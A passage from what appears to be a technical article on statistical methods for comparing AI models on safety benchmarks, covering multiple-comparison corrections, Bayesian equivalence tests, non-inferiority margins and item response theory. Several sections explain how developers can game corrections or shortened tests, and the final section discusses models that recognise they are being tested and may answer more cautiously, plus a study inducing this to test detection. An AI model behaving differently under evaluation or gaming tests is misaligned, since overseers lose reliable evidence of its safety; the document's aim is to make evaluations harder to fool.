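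That may be an acceptable trade-off when there are many comparisons. In an example from the University of Helsinki's *HDS 2. False discovery rate*, an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 produced 139 findings, of which 49 were false. Bonferroni produced 27, all of them true, but missed many real effects. Bonferroni is also stricter than it needs to be when many of the differences are real. *Multiple testing* shows that Bonferroni limits the family-wise error rate to α multiplied by the share of comparisons with no real difference. With α at 5 per cent, if 200 of 276 pairs of models truly differed, the limit would be about 1.4 per cent.

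Comparisons of models may not meet the condition for using Benjamini–Hochberg. The proofs in Wang (2022), *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, cover p-values that are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence. Pairwise comparisons are not independent, because each model appears in many of them and an unlucky score affects every comparison that includes that model. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version works under any dependence, but it divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/c. In the example, this leaves one finding instead of four. With 276 pairs, the limits would be about six times stricter.

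### How to game a correction

With the Bonferroni correction, a developer can hide a real difference between two models by adding more models to the comparison. Four models form six pairs, so the significance limit is 0.0083, and a difference with a p-value of 0.004 is significant. Adding two models raises the number of pairs to 15 and lowers the limit to 0.0033, so the same difference is no longer significant. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues point out that this is tempting for anyone who wants to claim that a new method is not significantly worse than the best one. The developer of a less safe model could do the same, and the added models would make the comparison look more thorough.

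Holm's limits depend on the other p-values as well as on their number. In the example with four rivals, the p-value of 0.030 fails. If the developer drops the rival with 0.045, three comparisons remain with limits of 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, and 0.030 passes. It also passes if the developer instead replaces that rival with an obviously unsafe one, for which p is 0.0001. The new comparison comes first in the order, and 0.030 moves to last, where the limit is 0.05. Neither change affects the evidence about the rival with 0.030.

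Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues measured how often such changes matter, using 23 time-series classifiers and their published results on 108 datasets. They chose four strong classifiers (DrCIF, HC2, Hydra and MultiRocket) and added four of the other 19, which they could do in 3,876 ways. For each set of eight, they ran Wilcoxon tests on all pairs, applied Holm's correction and recorded which of the original four differed significantly from one another. They found four patterns:

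| Pattern among the same four classifiers | Sets of companions that produced it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| i | 123 | 3% |
| ii | 1,876 | 48% |
| iii | 680 | 18% |
| iv | 1,197 | 31% |

No pattern appeared in a majority of the sets, and a second group of four classifiers also produced four patterns. Every set had 28 pairs, so Bonferroni's limit would have been 0.0018 each time, and its results for the original four classifiers could not have changed. The drawback of Holm's greater power is that its results can depend on which other classifiers are included, even when their number is fixed.

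Benjamini–Hochberg has the opposite weakness to Bonferroni, because adding obvious differences makes it more lenient. If a p-value of 0.03 is the smallest of ten and the others are all above 0.05, its limit is 0.005, so it fails. If the analyst adds 40 comparisons with p-values near zero, 0.03 becomes the 41st of 50 and its limit rises to 0.041, so it passes. A tester comparing five models, which make ten pairs, could get nearly the same result by adding five more models, each obviously less safe than the last. This would add 35 obvious differences and raise the limit to 0.040.

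The procedure still controls the false discovery rate, because one or two false findings among 41 is about 5 per cent. But this gives little protection to a reader who cares only about the doubtful pair, since nobody doubted the other 40 findings. Plain Benjamini–Hochberg never declares a result significant if its p-value is above α, but adaptive versions, which estimate from the data how many null hypotheses are true, can. *I can make any p-value statistically significant with adaptive FDR procedures* (Simply Statistics, 2015) shows a p-value of 0.8 becoming an adjusted value of 0.0001 when enough tiny p-values accompany it.

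### The Multiple Comparison Matrix

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose to stop correcting altogether. Their Multiple Comparison Matrix has a row and a column for each method, ordered by mean score. Each cell gives the mean difference between two methods, the number of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. For the invented models, the cells would contain:

| Comparison | Mean difference | Wins / ties / losses | p-value |
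|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +8.6 | 2 / 0 / 3 | 0.81 |
| A against C | +1.0 | 5 / 0 / 0 | 0.06 |
| C against B | +7.6 | 2 / 0 / 3 | 0.81 |

Adding or removing C has no effect on the first row. Reading the three statistics together also helps prevent misinterpretation. A's lead over C is tiny but perfectly consistent, so that comparison has both the smallest mean difference and the smallest p-value. A reader who saw only the p-values could easily misjudge the size of that lead. The win count shows that B's low mean does not come from losing most tasks.

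In their own example with five classifiers, eight of the ten uncorrected p-values are below 0.05. Six of those would remain significant after Holm's correction. MultiROCKET beats H-InceptionTime on 60 datasets, loses on 36 and ties on 12, with a p-value of 0.0149. This is below 0.05 but above Holm's limit of 0.0125 for that comparison.

They have other reasons besides gaming for dropping corrections. A correction reduces false findings but misses more real ones, and they see no reason why researchers should always prefer that tradeoff. With corrections, two studies that compare different numbers of methods can also reach opposite conclusions about the same pair from identical evidence. And a proper correction would have to count every variant the researchers tried and discarded, which is seldom possible.

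The argument about discarded variants also applies to uncorrected p-values, which are even less trustworthy than they look if researchers have run many tests that nobody counted. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues partly accept this, and advise readers to treat the p-value as a description of how strongly two sets of results differ, not as a prediction about new data. But their software prints cells in bold when the p-value is below 0.05, and many readers will treat bold type as conclusive.

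Those verdicts would often be wrong in a large comparison. If 24 models were equally safe, about 14 of the 276 pairs (5 per cent) would still show a statistically significant difference, provided that the suite had enough tasks for the test to reach its nominal error rate. These false findings would tend to involve the same few models, because a model with lucky scores could seem safer than several others at once.

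A better way to limit the correction is to make fewer comparisons. Demšar notes that researchers testing only whether a new method beats the existing ones do not need to compare the existing ones with each other. Comparing a new model with 23 others takes 23 tests instead of 276, and the suite then needs ten tasks instead of 14 before any pair can differ significantly. In the C4.5 example, Demšar found no significant differences among the four versions with the Nemenyi test. When he compared the three tuned versions only with the standard one and applied Holm's correction, two of them differed significantly from it.

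The analyst has to choose those comparisons before seeing the results. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines from a network of algorithm researchers, recommends choosing the tests as part of the experimental design and publishing exact p-values. Publishing them also helps with gaming, because raw Wilcoxon p-values do not depend on the pool and readers who have all of them can apply whatever correction suits their question.

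### Replacing the p-value with three probabilities

A p-value cannot show that two models are about equally safe, with or without a correction. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, propose a Bayesian signed-rank test that can. The analyst first chooses a range of differences too small to matter, called the zone of practical equivalence. For classifiers, the paper suggests one percentage point either way. The test then gives the probability that the first method is better by more than this margin, the probability that the second is, and the probability that the two are practically equivalent.

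To calculate these, a program gives the tasks random weights that add up to 1. It also includes an imaginary tied task, with about half the influence of a real one, as the prior. The program then takes every pair of tasks i and j, including each task with itself, and averages their two differences. The total weight in favour of the first model is

θ = Σ wᵢwⱼ, over all pairs for which (dᵢ + dⱼ)/2 is greater than r

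where d is the difference on a task, w is the task's weight and r is the edge of the zone. The program calculates similar totals for the other two outcomes, draws new weights and repeats the process 150,000 times. The probability of an outcome is the share of draws in which it has the largest total.

Benavoli and colleagues compared five classifiers on 54 datasets. Three of the pairs show how little a p-value reveals about equivalence:

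| Pair | Wilcoxon p-value | First is better | Equivalent | Second is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, J48 | 0.463 | 0.228 | 0.004 | 0.768 |
| AODE, hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.042 |
| J48, J48 graft | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The first two pairs both have large p-values, but the two methods are almost certainly equivalent in only one of them. In the other pair, one method is almost certainly meaningfully better, but the data don't show which. The difference in the last pair is statistically significant but too small to matter.

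More data makes a test more likely to find a trivial difference statistically significant. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) simulated two classifiers that differed by a trivial amount, and with 50 datasets the Wilcoxon test found a significant difference about 25 per cent of the time. A Bayesian hierarchical test, which also uses the variation within each dataset, became better at detecting equivalence as datasets were added, but it may detect fewer of the differences that matter.

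For A and B, with an equivalence zone of one point, the Bayesian signed-rank test gives a probability of about 0.60 that A is safer, 0.40 that they are equivalent and zero that B is safer, because B's three leads of exactly one point fall inside the zone. With a zone of half a point, the probability that B is safer rises to about 0.3. The result depends heavily on the zone, and a one-point difference is not trivial for a model that is safe on nearly every request. A tester could instead define the zone by the relative change in unsafe answers, and should publish results for more than one width.

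Adding or removing other models does not change the probabilities for a pair. But an analyst who looks through 276 sets of probabilities for the most striking one can still be misled by chance. Benavoli and colleagues prefer to choose a threshold based on how bad each mistake would be. If a wrong decision is 20 times as bad as making no decision, the analyst should decide only when the probability is above 95 per cent. If wrongly declaring a model safe enough is 100 times as bad as making no decision, the threshold rises to 99 per cent.

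### Showing that a model is no less safe

Developers often want to show that an update has not made a model less safe. A finding of "no significant difference" does not establish this, because a weak test can easily produce that finding even when safety has changed. When Benavoli and colleagues compared classifiers on one dataset at a time, 341 of 540 comparisons were not significant. They could say with 95 per cent probability that the classifiers were practically equivalent in only 74 of those, and the other 267 were undecided.

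A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the developer. The tester first sets a margin, the largest loss of safety that would be acceptable. The null hypothesis is that the new model is worse than the old one by at least that margin. The developer has to reject this hypothesis, usually by showing that the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of the margin. This is a one-sided version of the equivalence check described earlier, because the developer doesn't need to rule out that the new model is much safer.

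Suppose the margin is two points. In the earlier comparison of 188 and 190 safe answers out of 200, the interval ran from 3.5 points in favour of the first model to 5.5 in favour of the second. The second model scored higher, but it fails the non-inferiority test because it could be 3.5 points worse than the first. In the paired example with 1,000 items, the interval ran from A being 0.1 points worse than B to 1.9 points worse. A is significantly less safe than B but also non-inferior to it, because even 1.9 points is within the margin.

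The second result shows that the choice of margin matters a great deal. If a model's share of safe answers falls by two points, from 94 to 92 per cent, its unsafe answers increase by a third. Regulators or outside testers should therefore set the margin before testing, and make it smaller for graver harms. Smaller margins require more test items. If two models are both safe on 95 per cent of requests, a tester needs about 1,900 items per model for an 80 per cent chance of showing non-inferiority within two points, and about 7,500 within one point. Testing both models on the same items can reduce these numbers considerably.

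### Worse on no task, or worse on some task

When a suite has several tasks, a developer may claim that an update is non-inferior (no worse) on every task, while a critic may claim that it is worse on at least one. These claims sound like opposites, but they need different corrections for multiple comparisons.

The developer's claim needs no correction, because every task has to pass its own test at the full 0.05 level. If the update is unacceptably worse on some task, the claim can succeed only if that task's test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time. However, requiring every task to pass reduces power. If each test has an 80 per cent chance of passing an acceptable model, and the tests are independent, such a model passes all five tasks only 33 per cent of the time and all twelve only 7 per cent of the time.

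The critic's claim needs a correction for multiple comparisons, because each task adds another chance of a false alarm. If twelve independent tasks are each tested at the 0.05 level, an unchanged model will appear better or worse on at least one of them 46 per cent of the time. The Bonferroni correction keeps that rate to at most 5 per cent by requiring the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/12, or 0.0042.

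A correction meant for critics who claim that a model got worse can hide serious harm when a developer uses it to claim that the model did not. If an update raises the number of unsafe answers on a self-harm task from 10 to 24 out of 200, the p-value is about 0.012. After correcting for twelve tasks, the developer could report no significant regression. The update would fail a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin, because the confidence interval for the increase in unsafe answers runs from 1.6 to 12.4 percentage points and so extends above the margin.

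Dror and colleagues connect the two claims by asking on how many tasks one method is really better. They work with N separate p-values, one for each task, and put them in order. For each number u from 1 to N, they test whether there is a real difference on at least u tasks:

p(at least u) = (N − u + 1) × (the u-th smallest p-value)

For "at least one task", the combined p-value is N times the smallest p-value, which is Bonferroni's rule. For "all tasks", it is the largest p-value, with no correction. The estimated number of tasks is the largest u for which the combined p-values for 1 through u are all at most 0.05. This estimate exceeds the true number at most 5 per cent of the time, even if the tasks are related.

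Their comparison of two programs that classify product reviews as positive or negative has twelve tasks, ten of which have p-values below 0.05. After correction, the sixth smallest p-value is still below 0.05 (7 × 0.0038 = 0.027), but the seventh is not (6 × 0.0119 = 0.071). The evidence therefore supports a real difference on at least six tasks, not ten. In simulations with 100 independent tasks and no real differences, simply counting significant results found at least one difference 96 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for the corrected count.

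The simple count of significant differences can also be too low. Demšar imagines a method that beats another on all 1,000 datasets, but never by a significant amount. The count would be zero, although nobody would put that result down to luck. For independent tasks, Dror and colleagues instead combine the p-values by Fisher's method, so that many weak results can add up to strong evidence. When they compared two programs for analysing grammar on seven kinds of text, only two differences were significant individually, but Fisher's method supported at least five. However, in simulations with related tasks and no real differences, the method wrongly found at least one difference 23 per cent of the time. Safety tasks that reuse or translate the same harmful requests would be related in this way, so the Bonferroni version is safer for them.

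Dror and colleagues use Holm's procedure to identify which tasks differ, since a count of them does not show this. One of their examples shows that the direction of each difference needs checking too. In a comparison of two programs that label parts of speech in 23 languages, Holm's procedure picks out six languages, and they report that a program called MIMICK outperforms its rival in all six. In their own accuracy figures, however, the rival scores higher in three of the six (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian). A two-sided p-value shows only that two results differ, so someone who counts the tasks on which an update is less safe should use one-sided tests or check the sign of every difference before counting it.

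## Scores weighted by difficulty and discrimination

The weights in a weighted mean can come from the models' own answers. The simplest method gives more weight to tasks that more models fail, on the assumption that a safe answer to an easy request reveals little. Item response theory estimates both how hard each task is and how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones, then uses those estimates to score the models.

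### Weights from failure rates

Let fⱼ be the average failure rate on task j across the model pool. The weight of the task is then its share of all the failure rates:

wⱼ = fⱼ / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

If the pool contains only A and B from the invented suite, the average failure rates are 5.5, 4.5, 6.5, 26 and 19 per cent. Tasks 4 and 5 receive 73 per cent of the weight, mostly because B did badly on them, and A leads B by 17.1 points. Now let a model D join, with safe-response rates of 40, 40, 40, 95 and 95. It fails tasks 1 to 3 so often that most of the weight moves there, and A's lead falls to 6.9 points:

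| Weights | Share on tasks 1–3 | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60% | 8.6 |
| Failure rates of A and B | 27% | 17.1 |
| Failure rates of A, B and D | 68% | 6.9 |
| Failure rates of A, B and eight models that always fail tasks 1–3 and never fail tasks 4–5 | 96% | −0.1 |

A and B gave the same answers in every row. In the last row B ranks above A, so the order can depend on the pool, as it does with mean ranks.

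*InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that repair computer infrastructure, weights the checks in each task by difficulty. Each check gets a weight of (1 − p) + 0.1, where p is the share of recorded attempts that passed it. The 0.1 ensures that routine checks still count. An agent that passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest would score 0.875 with equal weights and about 0.53 with these. *InfraBench* calls the weights "population-dependent by construction" and froze them after the first round of 18 agent configurations. Later entrants therefore cannot change a published score, but the choice of the first 18 still affects every score.

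The choice of formula also affects the scores. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes weighting each question by the inverse of its solve rate, 1/p. Among items that most models pass, these weights vary far less than failure-rate weights. An item that 90 per cent of models pass gets ten times the weight of one that 99 per cent pass under failure-rate weights, but only 1.1 times the weight under inverse solve rates. With A and B as the pool, the inverse formula gives A a lead of 9.9 points instead of 17.1. *How Robust are Model Rankings* (2021) tested many such schemes, with between two and seven levels of difficulty, on two text-classification datasets and found that the weighting changed the rankings on both.

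Designers can avoid dependence on the pool of models by fixing the weights in advance. *PolyMath* (2025), a set of mathematics problems in four difficulty levels, weights the levels 1, 2, 4 and 8, so one problem at the top level counts as much as eight at the lowest. The doubling is arbitrary, but it does not depend on which models are tested. *RankLLM* (2026) instead treats a question's difficulty as depending entirely on which models pass and fail it. It rates a question as harder when strong models fail it and a model as stronger when it passes hard questions, so it has to calculate both ratings together.

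### The two-parameter model

Item response theory also estimates models and items together, but starts from an explicit formula for the chance of a safe answer. The most common version in safety research is the two-parameter logistic model:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the AI model's ability, which here means its tendency to answer safely. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a safe answer is as likely as an unsafe one. Its discrimination, a, sets how steeply the probability of a safe answer rises around that point. Abilities have no natural unit, so analysts usually assume they follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

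An item's information measures how much one answer to it narrows down a model's ability:

I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

Consider two items of difficulty 1, one sharp (a = 2) and one blunt (a = 0.5):

| Ability | Sharp item: chance of safe answer | Information | Blunt item: chance of safe answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.42 | 38% | 0.059 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 0.063 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 62% | 0.059 |
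| 4 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 82% | 0.037 |

For a model of ability 1, the sharp item gives as much information as 16 blunt ones. For a model of ability 4, it gives less than one blunt item does, because such a model almost always passes it and the result is predictable. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With a hundred items like the sharp one, the standard error would be about 0.1 for the first model and about 1 for the second.

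### Why difficulty does not change the order

When every AI model answers every item, the two-parameter model weights each answer by the item's discrimination, not its difficulty. A safe answer to a hard item therefore earns no more credit than a safe answer to an easy item with the same discrimination.

The reason lies in the equation for the ability estimate. Write xⱼ = 1 if the model answered item j safely and 0 if it did not. The ability that makes the model's answers most probable is the value of θ at which

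a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ = a₁P₁(θ) + a₂P₂(θ) + … + aₙPₙ(θ)

The left side adds up the discriminations of the items that the model answered safely. The right side is the total that a model of ability θ would reach on average. This average follows the same curve for every model and rises with θ, so a model with a larger total on the left always gets a higher ability. Difficulty appears only on the right, where it affects how far apart the models' abilities are but not their order.

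The resulting ranking can be odd. In an invented example, item 1 is easy and has a discrimination of 2, while items 2 to 4 are hard and have discriminations of 0.5 each. A model that is safe only on the easy item scores 2. A model that is safe on all three hard items but fails the easy one scores 1.5 and ranks lower. The formula gives no extra credit for hard items because an unsafe answer to an easy item counts against a model as much as a safe answer to a hard one counts in its favor.

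In the one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, all items have the same discrimination. The weighted total is then the number of safe answers multiplied by a constant, so if every AI model answers every item, Rasch scores give the same ranking as raw scores, on a different scale. The Rasch model can still be useful for studying items or for comparing AI models that answered different items.

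Item difficulty affects how models rank when they answer different items. Five safe answers out of ten hard items may indicate a higher ability than eight out of ten easy ones, but raw percentages would rank the model with eight higher.

### Differences near the ceiling

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model separately to six safety tasks. Four came from HELM, with results for 77 to 82 models, and the team ran the other two on 29 models. On every task, the estimated abilities ranked the models in almost the same order as the raw scores, with correlations between 0.97 and 1.00.

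Spagliardi and colleagues argue that the method separates models with similar raw scores, which would be a reason to use it even if it hardly changes their order. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models had safe-response rates above 95 per cent, but their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with rates of 95.7 and 99.9 per cent could be nearly five units apart, on a scale where one unit is the assumed standard deviation across all models.

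Much of that spread comes from the scale. The task has 1,000 items, so the first model gave 43 unsafe answers and the second gave one. That difference is clearly large even without item response theory, and an ordinary significance test would confirm it. The logit of the raw rate widens the gap in much the same way, giving 3.1 for the first model and 6.9 for the second. If percentages near 100 are too close together to compare easily, evaluators could report the number of unsafe answers instead, which requires no statistical model.

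A model with five unsafe answers and a model with one might be a unit or more apart in ability, yet the sign test on the items where they disagree gives a p-value of 0.125 at best. Ability estimates are less certain for the safest models because their few unsafe answers provide little information. If every item had a discrimination of 1, the standard error would be roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of unsafe answers, or about 0.15 for a model with 43 and 1.0 for a model with one. The best estimate for a model with no unsafe answers would be infinite without the prior, the bell curve assumed for abilities, so that assumption largely determines how far ahead of the others the model appears.

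Unequal discriminations can also make the top of the ranking depend on very few items. One unsafe answer to an item with a discrimination of 3 lowers a model's score more than five unsafe answers to items with a discrimination of 0.5. That is reasonable if the first item really does discriminate six times as strongly, but an analyst should check, because the order of two models that differ only in these answers depends on it. A simple check is to divide the items at random into two halves, estimate abilities from each half, and see whether the leading models keep their order.

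The evidence that the formula describes safety data at all is better. Stanford AIMS fitted the one-parameter version to HELM's XSTest results, 36,450 answers from 81 models, after hiding a fifth of the answers. Its reported figures imply that, in about 90 per cent of pairs of one hidden safe answer and one hidden unsafe answer, the fitted model gives the safe answer the higher probability of being safe. This test mostly reflects large differences between items and between models, so it provides little evidence on whether the method can order the best few models.

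### How stable the item estimates are

A discrimination estimated from a few dozen models can be badly wrong. If the 60 safest models in a pool all pass an item and the other 40 all fail it, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Such perfect splits hardly ever happen in human testing, where there are thousands of test-takers, but some occur by luck when a hundred or so models are tested on thousands of items. Those items would then receive the most weight.

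Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the problem on their eight benchmarks. They split the AI models into two halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each half, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those items kept on average 28 per cent of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38 per cent on HarmBench.

The remedy is regularisation, which adds priors that make extreme values less plausible unless the data strongly support them. With priors on discrimination and on each item's general level, the share of estimated discrimination that the most discriminating items retained in a new set of models rose to 68 per cent on AdvBench and 76 per cent on HarmBench. Most items' estimates hardly changed. Items picked for high discrimination are still likely to discriminate less well in new models than their estimates suggest.

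The case for adding a discrimination parameter is less settled than its popularity suggests. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' tests, the statistical evidence that items differ in discrimination was overwhelming on all eight benchmarks, with estimates varying roughly tenfold within each. But BIC, a standard criterion for choosing between statistical models that penalises each added parameter heavily, favoured the one-parameter version on seven of the eight. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty, since the two-parameter version adds between 200 and 1,300 parameters and the data come from about 170 AI models. That is a fair reply to the claim that all items discriminate equally well, but a weaker one to someone who would rank by raw score because they doubt that so few AI models can show which items discriminate best.

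### Adaptive and shortened tests

The more practical reason to fit these statistical models is to test with fewer items. If most items provide little information, a tester can skip them. A static test gives every AI model the same short list of informative items. In an adaptive test, each AI model's next item depends on its answers so far.

The adaptive procedure starts by assuming an ability of 0 and gives the model the item that is most informative at that level. If that item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, a safe answer raises the estimate to 0.52. The program then picks an item that is informative near that ability. If this second item has a difficulty of 0.52 and the same discrimination, an unsafe answer lowers the estimate to 0.17. The estimate changes less as answers accumulate, and the test stops after a set number of items.

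Spagliardi and colleagues tried this on models that they had left out when estimating the item parameters. They asked how many items an adaptive test needed before its ranking of ten such models had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking by full raw score:

| Task | Items in full | Items in adaptive test | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
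| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The headline saving of 80 to 99.9 per cent comes from the first four rows. On HarmBench, a random selection of items did as well as the adaptive test. On SafetyBench, the adaptive test never reached 0.90 in the range searched, while about 556 random items were enough. Adaptive tests should help most where a few items discriminate much better than the rest, but this did not reliably predict the results. SimpleSafetyTests has the most uniform items of the six benchmarks and still benefited.

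A correlation of 0.90 is also a modest target. If ten models are ranked and every neighbouring pair swaps places (first with second, third with fourth, and so on), the correlation between the two rankings is still 0.94. A test that meets the target can separate safer models from less safe ones in a mixed group, but it can easily rank the wrong model first.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set a stricter goal, which was to recover the full score itself. About ten adaptive items estimated the scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18 to 34 per cent less error than ten random items, a saving of 97 to 99 per cent compared with the full benchmarks. They also built three static tests of 25 items, one for each of the separate traits that they found in the suite:

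| Static test | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical error of 0.047 is nearly five percentage points. With an error that size, we could tell that a new version of a model had become much less safe, but not distinguish a score of 94 per cent from one of 95.

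The advantage of adaptive selection shrinks quickly as tests get longer. At 25 items, its lead over random selection on the individual benchmarks had narrowed to between 4 and 21 per cent. By 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. On a composite of the whole suite, random selection needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones, and beyond 100 items the two methods did not clearly differ.

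Results from capability tests are similar. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of shortening 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, scores from random subsets differed from the full score by 3.47 points on average, compared with 3.65 for tinyBenchmarks, a method based on item response theory. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) found that predictions from the Rasch model were competitive on law, medicine and mathematics benchmarks but much worse than every alternative on a translation benchmark.

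Random selection occasionally draws a subset that gives scores far from the true ones. Ling and colleagues trace this to the similarity of modern models. Because the models tend to fail the same items, a subset that is too easy raises all their scores together, and testing more models does not average out the error. Their method, BestRand, draws many random subsets and keeps the one on which a few cheap models score closest to their average over a larger pool. It reduced the average error on text benchmarks to 2.92 points. An error that shifts every model's score alike matters a good deal when estimating a rate, but much less when only comparing which model is safer.

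The savings begin only after someone has run the full test on many models, because the item estimates come from those runs. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend the approach for expensive tests that testers will repeat often. Their full runs of SafetyBench and WMDP cost about $100 for 29 models, or less than $4 per model, so shortening those two tests would save very little money. Tests that need human judges or long agent tasks are better candidates for shortening.

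### Weights that depend on the pool

Spagliardi and colleagues warn that difficulty and discrimination describe an item only in relation to the models that took the test. An item that separated weak models from strong ones in 2024 may not separate current models, because they all pass it. Since discriminations serve as weights, two models that fail different items can swap places when the pool of models changes, as they can under mean ranks. The one-parameter version avoids this problem when all models answer all items, because it then ranks them in the same order as their raw scores.

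Freezing the estimates, as *InfraBench* does with its weights, keeps the scores from shifting, but the estimates can still become outdated as new models appear. A tester who freezes them should run the full set on new models from time to time and check that the old curves still fit. The same check is needed when the test is translated, because an item may be harder in one language than in another for models of equal ability. Test-makers call this differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looks for it in translated exam questions by comparing each item with its English original.

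A more serious problem for safety is that the method assumes models that pass one item will tend to pass the others. An item gets a high discrimination if the models that pass it also do well on the rest of the task. But a new kind of attack might work on several of the models that otherwise look safest. Passing that item would not go along with passing the others, so its estimated discrimination would be close to zero and the unsafe answers would hardly affect the scores. The priors that Spagliardi and colleagues use do not allow a discrimination below zero, so the item would simply look uninformative. In education, it would be reasonable to suspect that such an item was badly written, but safety testers should read the answers before deciding, because it could be the most important item in the task.

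Before fitting, analysts remove items that every model fails. This is harmless if the aim is a ranking, but a regulator who wants to know what no model can yet handle safely would need a separate list of those items.

When developers publish only task totals, nobody can estimate the difficulty or discrimination of single items. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead applies a similar model to whole benchmark scores, and notes that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two similar halves gives it about twice the weight, although the underlying answers are the same. The plain mean over tasks has the same flaw, so evaluators still have to decide what counts as one task, even with a more sophisticated formula.

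### Severity, judges and leaked items

Difficulty measures how many models fail an item, which does not necessarily reflect how much harm the failure would do. A blunt request for a nerve agent is an easy item because nearly every current model refuses it, while a cleverly phrased request for a cruel joke is a hard one because many models comply. If tasks 4 and 5 of the invented suite contain insulting jokes, weighting by the failure rates of A and B puts 73 per cent of the weight on jokes and 27 per cent on mass-casualty weapons. Anyone who wants a score to reflect severity has to judge severity separately and publish those weights.

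The usual formulas also ignore how bad an unsafe answer was. HELM's judges give intermediate ratings, and Stanford AIMS keeps them in its record of the Anthropic Red Team results, but Spagliardi and colleagues count only the top rating as safe. A slight lapse and a complete set of harmful instructions therefore both score zero. Some versions of item response theory can handle graded answers, and Spagliardi and colleagues name them as a next step.

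Mistakes by the judge can look like properties of the item. If a judge wrongly fails most good answers to one prompt, perhaps because they discuss the danger instead of refusing outright, the item appears very hard. Mistakes that strike at random make the item appear blunt, because even the safest models sometimes fail it. A lenient judge has another effect, since even a very unsafe model then passes some of the time. The three-parameter model allows for this with a floor c:

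P(safe) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues examined, only HarmBench fitted better with a floor, and they suggest that a lenient judge may be the reason. They also found that scores are much more consistent on some tasks than on others. When they collected answers again from the same models, the typical model got a different score on 2.8 per cent of items on Do-Not-Answer, where a classifier judges the answers, and on 25 per cent on TruthfulQA, where the judge measures similarity to reference answers. Item estimates can help to find such problems by identifying items that the safest models fail more often than the others, which are good ones for a human to check first.

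Shortened tests are also easier to cheat on. A developer who learns which 25 items make up a static test can train a model to pass them without changing much else. Other researchers need published item discriminations to check the results, but developers can use them to see which items count most. Adaptive tests offer limited protection. Under the procedure above, every model starts at an ability of 0 and so gets the same first item, then one of two second items and one of at most four third items. For this reason, makers of adaptive tests for people commonly limit how often any item appears. A safety tester could do the same by choosing at random among the most informative items, or could keep the items secret and replace them regularly.

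### Checking a model's pattern of answers

Chow (2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models' awareness of being tested rose within a few months from almost nothing to nearly the level of American models (*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*). A model that suspects it is being tested might answer more cautiously than it would in ordinary use. None of the aggregates discussed so far would reveal this, because they treat test answers as typical of the model's behavior. Item response theory offers a partial check because it predicts both how many items a model of a given ability should pass and which ones.

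Person-fit statistics compare a model's pattern of answers with that prediction. The one that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use starts from the log-likelihood of the answers at the model's estimated ability:

l = Σ [xⱼ log Pⱼ + (1 − xⱼ) log(1 − Pⱼ)]

The statistic is then

l_z = (l − expected value of l) / standard deviation of l

A strongly negative value means that the pattern is improbable even for a model with that overall score. Take ten equally sharp items, five of which a certain model should pass 90 per cent of the time and five only 10 per cent. All the patterns below have five safe answers, so the raw score cannot distinguish them:

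| Easy items passed | Hard items passed | l_z |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 2 | −3.2 |
| 0 | 5 | −9.5 |

To test the method, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be unusually cautious during an evaluation, either on every item or only on some. They then compared the results on 196 HarmBench items with those of 171 models given no such instruction, and set the threshold to flag 10 per cent of those 171.

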